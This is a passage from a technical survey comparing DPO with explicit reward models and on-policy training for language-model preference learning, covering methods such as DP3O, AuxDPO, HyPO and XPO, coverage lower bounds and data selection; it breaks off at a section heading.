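χPO changes the penalty in DPO but keeps its main shortcut, which is that the policy doubles as the reward model. Other researchers think this shortcut is what wastes data, because an explicit reward model fitted to the same pairs often ranks new responses more accurately. Both models have seen the same judgements, so the more accurate one must have got more out of them.

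Explicit and implicit reward models differ only in how they compute the reward. Both run the prompt and response through a language model, which turns the text into lists of a few thousand numbers, called hidden representations, that encode its meaning. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the whole response. The implicit reward depends on the language model's output layer, which converts hidden representations into probabilities for the next token.

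### A test with known rewards

To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they fitted a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to human judgements from HH-RLHF and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "golden" reward model to relabel the pairs and later to evaluate the results. The training set had 4,700 prompts from single-turn conversations, and the policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

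Offline DPO trained on the relabelled pairs directly. Iterative DPO used them only to fit an explicit reward model, which started from the same network as the policy. Training then ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. Iterative DPO did better at both model sizes. With the larger model, its win rates against the reference policy and against the dataset's preferred responses averaged 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

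The usual explanation is that a policy learns more from its own responses. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the iterative runs but used the policy's implicit reward to pick the best and worst responses. The win rate fell to 66.8%. By this reckoning, fresh responses account for 3.5 points of the 9.4-point gap and explicit labels for the other 5.9. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Two further rounds raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels, but only to 11.1% with implicit labels.

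Direct measurements support this view. On validation pairs, the explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the golden model's than the implicit models' were. The explicit model was also better at finding the best and worst of a policy's responses to a prompt, whether there were 2 or 16 to choose from.

Two details weaken this comparison. Zhang and colleagues write that they used the same learning rate and batch size in all their experiments, but their appendix lists a learning rate for the explicit model that is ten times as high as the policy's. At the policy's batch size of 64, one pass over 4,700 prompts is about 73 updates, so the DPO policy may be undertrained. Their formula for the implicit probability also leaves out β, which the DPO loss includes. If this is more than a misprint, it inflates every implicit reward gap twentyfold at their setting of β = 0.05. The rankings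 would stay the same, but the probabilities would look much worse than they are.

### Distilling the reward model into the policy

If an explicit model learns more from the pairs, it might improve DPO even without new responses. Zhang and colleagues' method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), begins by fitting an explicit preference model to the dataset. For each pair, this model then estimates p̂, the probability that a judge would pick the response that actually won. Finally, the policy trains on the same pairs with a soft label t in place of the bare verdict:

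t = α + (1 − α) p̂

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the same verdict. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original label keeps its influence, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

The size of each update is proportional to t − p. In DPO t is always 1, so every update moves the policy further towards the winner, even when p is already 99%. With p̂ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, t is 0.85. Once p exceeds 0.85, updates move the policy back, so a close comparison can't push it to an extreme.

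Soft labels also remove some of the randomness from the training data. Suppose judges prefer a to b 70% of the time and the policy predicts 60%. With hard labels, the loss is 0.51 if a happens to win and 0.92 if b does, which averages 0.63. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is 0.63 every time. A loss that varies less is a better guide to which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any policy, labels made from the true probabilities never increase the variance of the training loss and almost always reduce it.

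But p̂ is only an estimate. The bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for DP3O has one term that shrinks with the variance of the loss and another equal to (1 − α) times the average error of p̂, up to a constant. More soft labelling lowers the variance but adds more of the preference model's error. The proof also treats the preference model as fixed in advance, although it was trained on the same noisy labels it is supposed to smooth out.

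d-DPO is an earlier distillation method that uses least squares to fit the policy's implicit reward gaps to those of the explicit reward model.

| Method | Responses | Labels | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | From the dataset | Original | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| d-DPO | From the dataset | Explicit reward gaps | 64.59% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | From the dataset | Original and explicit soft labels | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |
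| Iterative DPO | New | Implicit, hard | 66.76% | – |
| Iterative DPO | New | Explicit, hard | 72.69% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | New | Explicit, soft | 74.25% | – |

DP3O closes half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It takes 42% less time than iterative DPO, but 68% more than plain DPO. Softening the labels doesn't explain the gain by itself, because two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO, at 54.7% and 58.3%. Soft labels from an implicit model also helped less than those from an explicit one.

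On real benchmarks the gains were smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. DP3O scored 17.6% to DPO's 15.1% with Mistral, and 19.3% to 18.2% with Llama 3. The two methods tied on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations. DP3O averaged one to two points more than DPO on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but both methods made the models worse at arithmetic. Llama 3 solved 46.3% of school maths problems before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 43.3% after DP3O. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

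A developer could also use a much larger network as the preference model. Any improvement might then come from what that network had learned from other data, so it would be weak evidence of how much information the pairs contain. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the preference model and the policy from the same network.

A more serious worry is that the preference model may be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O's average win rate was 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for plain DPO. With 45% flipped, the labels were nearly random, and DP3O's lead over DPO shrank to about two points. Iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, and its responses beat those of its own reference policy only 17% of the time. The unreliable explicit model did more harm than good when it was used to assign hard labels to new responses.

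Another test gives only weak evidence that distillation tolerates a misspecified model. The true preferences came from a language model acting as a judge, so they didn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The explicit model still predicted 82.4% of them correctly, and the policy distilled from it beat the reference policy 77.1% of the time. But a prompted judge that was right only 52.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, produced a policy with a win rate of 70.4%. The test also didn't include a plain DPO run for comparison.

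### How implicit rewards generalise

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on one dataset and tested them on others, using chat, instruction-following and summarisation data. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

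*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the output layer. The argument is simplest when each response is a single token. The output layer holds a separate vector U for each token, and a token's log probability is U · h minus a normalising term, where h is the representation of the prompt. In the DPO loss, the normalising terms for responses a and b cancel, leaving (U_a − U_b) · h. If the representations stay fixed, training on a pair changes only the vectors of its two tokens.

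Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in the training data. The policy's vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero however many training pairs there are, and the policy ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model uses one weight vector for all responses, so if "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, the reward for "Sure" goes up too.

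Longer responses share many tokens, and real training also changes the representations, so the contrast is less stark. But Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. They trained models to favour four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

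They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
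| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model is clearly better when the subject stays the same and the wording changes. This is roughly what happens when a policy writes new answers to familiar prompts, so the result fits the experiments with iterative DPO. But explicit models also fail when the subject changes. Those trained on maths did no better than chance on chat and code. Those trained on chat scored ten points below implicit models on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues saw no such reversal, perhaps because their datasets were more alike. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a DPO-trained Llama model averages 55.4 and two explicit reward models of the same size average 64.7 and 68.0, but these models were trained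 on different data.

Another common explanation is that judging an answer is easier than writing one, and DPO has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be very hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet it never produced a correct route itself. This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on how much a probability has changed. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires a 22,000-fold increase, but correct answers that started at one in 10^30 would still almost never be generated. The difficulty of writing good answers may still hold DPO policies back, but it doesn't explain why their implicit rewards rank responses poorly.

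Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the implicit model is too flexible. In the smaller Pythia model, the explicit reward needs about 2,000 weights on top of the shared network, while the implicit model's output layer has 103 million. When they replaced the training labels with coin flips, DPO memorised nearly all of them in three passes, and the explicit model memorised almost none. A model that fits noise so readily will probably fit the noise in real labels too. But the experiment shows only how quickly each model fits noise, not how much it could eventually fit. Both models could adjust the shared network, which has over a billion weights, so the explicit one could presumably have memorised the labels with more training.

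### Policies that cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that DPO's derivation assumes a policy that can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real network can't, so its implicit reward can match only some reward functions. If the true reward function isn't one of them, DPO learns the closest one it can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

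The example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Any change in θ that makes the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best one, less likely.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, and β = 1. DPO fits the gap of 1 between their rewards by setting θ = 1. This lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 9% and the average reward to 0.85. If the dataset also contains enough of the other comparisons, an explicit reward model can learn all three rewards exactly. The two-stage method then sets θ to about −1, which gives an average reward of 1.42. More data in the same proportions doesn't help DPO, but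 if most comparisons are instead between the first two responses, DPO also moves θ in the right direction.

As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty is meant to stop them from absorbing anything else. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training with either method. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, so the result is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

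This account is in some tension with the experiment with random labels. Gopalan and colleagues blame a policy that is too rigid to express the true reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues found one flexible enough to memorise random labels. Both can be true, since a network may fit any labels on a few thousand pairs and still be unable to express the right reward for every possible response. If so, a policy trained on a dataset of ordinary size doesn't have to fit one comparison at the expense of another, unlike the policy in the example with three responses. How much this kind of misspecification harms a large model in practice is an open question.

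*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the two methods have the same objective only if the best policy under the KL penalty gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails, for example, when the reference policy gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one, the reward gap is 0.5 and β = 0.1. The best policy raises the relative probability of the preferred response by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, but the rejected response is still almost seven times as likely.

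But with an unrestricted policy, DPO reaches the same ratio, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the two methods give the same result even when judges have different preferences. DPO and RLHF therefore share the failure that Yang and colleagues describe, and an explicit reward model wouldn't fix it. Yang and colleagues usefully observe that the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to favour the rejected response, and they add a constraint to prevent this.

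In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better when the reward model, the policy model, or both are misspecified. They assume unlimited data and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
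| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either may win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

A separate reward model therefore does not always improve on DPO. If it is too weak, it loses information that DPO would have used. Shi and colleagues observed both outcomes with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, while DPO performed better when they trained the whole policy and froze most of the reward model.

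They argue that the policy is the likelier of the two to fall short, because it has more to learn. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so for each token it needs a value that takes account of everything that might follow:

q = β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations)

Suppose a first token can lead to either an excellent answer with reward 1 or a useless one with reward 0, and β = 0.1. If the reference policy then writes the excellent answer 1% of the time, q is 0.54. If it does so 10% of the time, q is 0.77. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different number because its target also depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

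### When the true reward is simple

This mixing can increase the amount of data needed even if both models can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which responses have two tokens and the unknown part of the reward depends on only k of d features of the first token. An explicit reward model can be fitted with an estimator that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Its squared error in the reward gaps on the training pairs is then at most of order √(k log d / n). DPO has to learn values that depend on all d features, because the continuations bring in the rest, and its error is at least of order d/n.

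With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 5 matter, and n = 2,000 pairs, these expressions give 0.13 for the explicit model and 0.5 for DPO, ignoring constants. The explicit model's advantage is provable only while n is below roughly d²/(k log d), here about 29,000. With 100,000 pairs, the explicit model's upper limit is 0.019 and DPO's lower limit is 0.01, so the theorem no longer shows which is better. Razin and colleagues also object that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and an estimator tailored to one particular reward. Developers generally train reward models without favoring solutions with few non-zero weights.

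Shi and colleagues did find a difference between explicit and implicit reward models under ordinary training. They trained GPT-2 Large as each type on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which judges rate answers for quality and safety. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. When data were scarce, the explicit models were more accurate on new pairs for both quality and safety, as one would expect if explicit reward learning needs fewer comparisons.

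## The view that the data do not contain enough information

A more cautious penalty or a better reward model can only make different use of the comparisons developers already have. If the policy that generated the data almost never writes the best response to a prompt, the dataset probably contains no comparisons that include it. Researchers who stress this gap think offline training falls short mainly because nobody collected the comparisons it needs.

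### The chance of missing a response

Suppose the data-generating policy gives a particular response to a prompt with probability p. A set of n pairs for that prompt contains 2n responses, so the chance that the response never appears is (1 − p)^(2n), or about exp(−2np). If p = 1/10,000, this chance is 82% with 1,000 pairs, and reducing it to 5% takes about 15,000 pairs for that one prompt.

The missing response may be the one that training is supposed to find. If its reward is 1, every other response has reward 0, and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty produces it 69% of the time. A learner that has never seen it has no direct evidence for preferring it to any other rare response.

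Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that fresh labels alone don't solve this problem. They study online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses in each round and a judge compares them. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO fails there because the policy keeps sampling the responses it already favours. For β below about 0.087, with constant probability, every policy trained in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable reward after the KL penalty. That is about 134,000 rounds with β = 0.01 but only six with β = 0.05, so the theorem is a serious obstacle only when β is very small.

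A simulation in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) shows the same thing with 1,000 possible responses, the best of which is rare at the start. A policy trained with DPO wrote 64 responses at a time over 5,000 iterations and never found the best one. By the end, it gave a worse response nearly every time. Three variants that encourage the policy to try unlikely responses all found the best one.

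### A lower bound for every offline learner

The learners in these examples never see the rare response. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues ask how quickly errors shrink once the dataset is large enough to contain that response.

Their hard case has one prompt and d possible responses. A policy gives response a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(θ_a), where π₀ is the initial policy and θ_a is an adjustable number. Learning the target policy π* therefore means learning d numbers, which are, up to a shared constant, the true rewards divided by the weight of the KL penalty. The target policy spreads its probability almost evenly, but the initial policy makes one response exp(R) times as likely as each of the others. The coverage coefficient C is then also about exp(R), which is about 22,000 when R = 10.

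The learner receives n pairs from the initial policy, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any method of learning from these pairs, there is a target for which, up to constants,

expected total error in θ ≥ d √(C/n)

expected KL divergence between π* and the learned policy ≥ the smaller of C/n and 1/d²

The first line follows from a rough count. Each rare response appears about 2n/C times in the data. Since m comparisons determine a reward gap to within about 1/√m, the error for each response is of order √(C/n), and there are d responses. The second line falls faster because the KL divergence grows with the square of the error in θ close to the target. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the error in θ but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter.

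No algorithm can beat the bound in the worst case, including DPO, explicit reward models and χPO, though a better algorithm may come closer to it. χPO's guarantee depends on the same ratio of coverage to the number of pairs. If another model wrote the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage of the target instead of the initial policy's.

The second line is less alarming than it looks because of the 1/d² ceiling. With 100 responses, the theorem's lower bound on the KL divergence is never above about 0.0001. All the candidate targets are nearly uniform, so a learner that mistakes one for another still ends up with a similar policy. The theorem limits how precisely one can learn the target, but it doesn't show that offline training must produce a bad model.

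### How fresh labels improve coverage

Kim and colleagues compare this limit with on-policy DPO, which trains in each round on a new batch of judged response pairs from the current policy and uses no exploration bonus.

Suppose the initial policy gives a good response with probability 1/20,000. A first batch of 100,000 pairs contains it about ten times. Ten comparisons give only a crude estimate of its reward, but that may be enough to raise its probability to 1/10. A second batch of the same size then contains it about 20,000 times, and the estimate becomes about 45 times as precise. If chance results in the first batch had raised the probability of a bad response instead, the second batch would contain just as many comparisons of that response, and they would correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

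In the proof, r is the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's. The error after the next round is of order √(C(r)/n), where C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r. A general bound on C(r) is exp(2r), which falls from about 22,000 at r = 5 to 148 at r = 2.5 and 1.2 at r = 0.1. Each round that reduces the distance therefore makes the next batch more informative. The first batch must contain at least order C pairs, because otherwise a rare response may appear too seldom for the learner to identify it as good.

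To bring the error in θ below ε, on-policy DPO needs a total number of labels of order

the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

whereas any offline learner needs at least order C/ε². Only the part that involves coverage grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. The other part is the ordinary cost of averaging out noisy labels, and it still grows with 1/ε². With R = 10 and C = 22,000, and ignoring constants and the number of features, the formulas give:

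| Tolerance ε | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 101,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

Fresh labels do not reduce the amount of data needed at a coarse tolerance, because both methods must first find the rare responses. At finer tolerances, the reduction grows until it reaches a factor of C/R², which is about 220 here. The table omits large constants. The proof requires batches about 2,800 times as large as C, before accounting for the number of features, so the table shows how the requirements grow but can't be used to estimate how much data to collect.

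Labels are most valuable at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the learner needs precision. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the batches in between can shrink, and the total number of labels is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

These results assume that every new label comes from the true source of preferences. If the labels come from another source, the policy converges to that source's preferences. Kim and colleagues also analyse training on the reward gaps computed by a reward model. These gaps contain no random noise, so the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but only until it reaches the reward model's error. Their theorems therefore don't explain why new responses would help when a reward model fitted to the old comparisons supplies the labels.

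The experiments used reward models trained on other data in place of the true source of preferences. For summarisation, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post in the TL;DR dataset, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. On-policy DPO repeated this for five rounds, while the offline run made five passes over the first round's data. On-policy training kept improving, but offline training stalled early and got worse after the first pass.

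For general chat, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Model | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, first round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, second round | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, third round | 45.4% |

Offline training achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from three on-policy rounds, and it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.2 versus 55.5). The on-policy runs also received new labels in every round. In the summarisation experiment, they had five sets of labels, while the offline run had one. The results show that more labels on better-chosen responses help, but not how many labels each method needs to reach the same quality.

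### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the learning method. They prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage by the reference policy, which they call global coverage. RLHF with an explicit reward model needs only partial coverage, even though both methods start from the same comparisons.

Their counterexample has three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses half the time each and never gives the third. DPO might return a policy that gives the first two 45% of the time each and the third 10%. The ratio between the first two is right, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of both are off by only about 0.01. But the policy gives a response that the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the penalised reward minus infinity. DPO's derivation includes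 a KL penalty, but its loss has no term for the third response.

RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on responses that the current policy generates. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R′/β. The reference policy therefore needs to cover only policies within this limit. Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO. For both methods, regret is at most of order C times the error of the learned reward on the dataset's responses, where C is the largest probability ratio over policies within the limit for RLHF and over all policies for DPO.

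The difference may be modest in practice. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which still allows a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in 485 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that this weakness of KL penalties keeps RLHF from achieving the stronger single-policy guarantee. A real language model also gives every response some positive probability, so its KL divergence may be very large but not infinite.

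Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty on new responses from the current policy. These responses need no labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the current and reference policies.

| Task and model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
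| Summarisation, Pythia 1.4B | KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B | Length-adjusted win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |

On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the Llama model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO used the same preferences as DPO, so its better score is evidence that missing comparisons don't explain all of DPO's shortfall. Some of the shortfall comes from DPO's failure to enforce its own penalty. But HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarisation, and Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's explicit reward model may generalise better.

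### Preferences that no reward can represent

Missing comparisons are a bigger problem when preferences don't follow from a single reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how response a compares with response b shows which has the higher reward, whatever other responses exist. Without such a model, how good a response is depends on the other responses, including those that no judge has compared with it.

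The usual goal in this setting is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of a minimax winner isn't enough to find one. In the simplest version of their example, the data contain only responses a and b, in equal numbers, and judges are indifferent between them. Two other responses, c and d, never appear. Judges are also indifferent between c and either a or b. The learner knows that one of two sets of preferences is true:

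| Comparison | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | Tie | d always wins |
| b against d | d always wins | Tie |
| c against d | c always wins | d always wins |

No reward function can represent either column. In the first, b and c tie, so they would need equal rewards, but d beats one and loses to the other. In the second, a and b tie, but d beats only a.

Under the first possibility, a is a minimax winner, and under the second, b is. Each makes up half the data, so C = 2 for both. Yet the dataset looks the same in either case, however large it grows, because d isn't in it. If the learner chooses a and the second possibility is true, d beats it every time. The same happens if it chooses b and the first is true. An equal mix of a and b loses to d 75% of the time under both. Response c loses to d under the second possibility, and d loses to c under the first.

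Huang and colleagues show that every algorithm, given any number of pairs, has an expected error of at least 1/8 under one of the two possibilities. On their scale, an error of 1/8 means that some rival beats the learned policy about 53% of the time. This minimum error is small, but more data of the same kind would not remove it.

The problem becomes solvable under a stronger condition called unilateral coverage. The data must include comparisons between the minimax winner and every possible rival, but needn't include comparisons between all pairs of rivals. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO with a guarantee under this condition. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) avoids the need for pessimism when the objective includes a KL penalty. Its proof shows that the learned policy stays close to the target policy if the estimated preferences are accurate for comparisons in which one response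 comes from the target policy, so the data needn't cover the learned policy.

### Designing and mixing the data

The lower bound of Kim and colleagues applies to pairs sampled from the initial policy, so it doesn't rule out collecting a better dataset in advance. Kim and colleagues show how to construct one when each response has a known list of d numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

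Their method builds on G-optimal design, a statistical technique that chooses measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. If every response has its own feature, the design samples all responses equally often, even those the initial policy rarely gives. If responses share features, it picks the ones that together give the most information about the weights. Developers draw half of each batch from this design and half from the current policy. The first round produces a policy with good coverage of the target, and the second makes it precise.

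Two rounds of about dR²/ε² labels each are enough, whatever the coverage coefficient. For d = 10, R = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 400,000 labels per round. The expression C/ε² gives 49 billion for the same values, although the two results measure error in slightly different ways. Since the design doesn't depend on the policy in training, developers can prepare the half of the data that relies on it before training starts. But finding the design requires a separate calculation for each prompt over all its possible responses, which is infeasible for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues report no experiment using the design on a language model.

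Exploration during training is another way to reach rare responses. Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which adds a term to the online DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. This pushes the policy towards responses it has rarely tried. XPO's term is almost the reverse of RPO's supervised term, which pulls the policy towards preferred responses in the data. Pessimism makes sense for a fixed dataset because no new comparisons will correct an optimistic mistake. When judges label new responses during training, their comparisons show whether an optimistic guess was right.

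In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) report that XPO needs about d²/ε² labels for policies defined by d features, whatever the initial coverage. They also prove that, even with exploration, any algorithm that finds responses by sampling from the model must draw at least on the order of C or exp(R/β) samples, whichever is smaller, where R is now the range of rewards. If a good response has a probability of one in 20,000, the model must write many thousands of responses to find it, but people may need to judge only a few of them.

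The form of optimism also matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a learner that looks for the most promising combination of policy and reward model. In one example, where rewards range over ten times β, this learner still has at least a 41% chance of never trying a particular response in its first 1,000 samples.

Developers can keep using an existing dataset when they begin to collect new labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, train on old and new pairs together and add an exploration term like XPO's. Their method shares a name with HyPO but, unlike HyPO, uses newly labelled responses.

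They measure the value of the old pairs by how many of the d feature directions those pairs leave poorly explored, a number they call d_hyb. With T new labels, regret is at most of order √(d × d_hyb / T), while no method that uses only old or only new pairs can guarantee worst-case regret below order √(d²/n) with n pairs. If the old data leave 10 of 100 directions unexplored, keeping regret to 0.1 takes about 100,000 new labels instead of a million. The old data don't have to include any good responses, because comparisons between two mediocre answers can still show how much judges value accuracy or brevity. The new labels can then go to whatever remains unknown.

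Bose and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features. Their method started from 500 old pairs on which offline methods did poorly, and it reached lower regret than purely online or offline training with the same total number of pairs. Neither the simulation nor the theory accounts for the fact that old labels in real projects may come from different judges with different standards.

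### Do worst-case bounds describe real datasets?

Such a lower bound shows that at least one problem is hard, but real datasets may be much easier. In Kim and colleagues' hard case, each response has its own separate parameter, so comparisons between some responses provide no information about the rest. Language is different because, although any particular wording of an answer is extremely rare, the dataset may contain many answers with the same content or style. Preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt, and they would be almost useless if nothing learned from one prompt applied to another.

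Kim and colleagues allow for this by defining coverage through features, so their coefficient can be far smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities. Song and colleagues go further and prove that DPO can sometimes learn to give the best response even if it never appears in the data.

Suppose a response can be accurate, polite, both or neither, and each quality adds 1 to the reward. The dataset only compares responses that have one quality or neither. From these comparisons, a model with one weight for each quality can infer that a response with both has reward 2. If the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time and each of the other three 33%, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives it 99.7% of the time. The probabilities of all the responses in the data fall, including the preferred ones. In the earlier example with four responses, this pattern was a sign of overoptimization, but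 here it is what training should produce.

Whether such an extrapolation succeeds depends on whether the features really combine in this way. If judges disliked polite answers that were also accurate, the same dataset would still lead to the same policy, which would be wrong 99.7% of the time, and the learner could not detect the error from the comparisons.

The strength of this view depends on what developers want the model to learn. A preference for shorter or clearer answers will show up in many ordinary comparisons, so a fixed dataset may teach it well. Foster and colleagues are more concerned with correct new proofs and programs that the initial model would hardly ever write. Comparisons between failed proofs may provide little information about what a successful one looks like, in which case a better algorithm for the same pairs is unlikely to help.

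## The view that better-chosen and better-recorded comparisons matter more than the algorithm

Developers who can't collect new comparisons can choose which existing ones to train on, and sometimes they can recover details that the dataset's makers discarded. Some researchers think these decisions affect the result more than the choice of algorithm. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with DPO on a tenth of UltraFeedback. These models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the same models trained on the whole dataset. If DPO does better without nine-tenths of the pairs, choosing pairs well may improve results more than changing the loss function.

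### What a binary label leaves out

Most pairs are judged only once, so the dataset records which response won but not how much better it was. Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct and the other is dangerous, while two answers to a history question differ only in tone. DPO's loss treats the two pairs alike. If many judges compared each pair, the win rates would reveal the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 55% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

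The label also doesn't record whether the responses are good. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* points out that both may be good, both may be bad, or there may be one of each. It makes sense to imitate two good responses and avoid two bad ones, but DPO trains the model to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's in every case.

Large reward gaps are especially hard to measure by counting wins. Estimating a gap near 0 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 verdicts on the same pair. Estimating a gap of 5 takes about 15,000, because the better response wins 99.3% of the time and so each verdict adds little information. If a judge instead states the size of the gap, with a typical error of 1, 100 judgements give the same standard error in either case.

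Such statements often exist already, such as the preference strengths behind HH-RLHF and the scores in UltraFeedback, but standard DPO uses neither.

### Training on rating gaps

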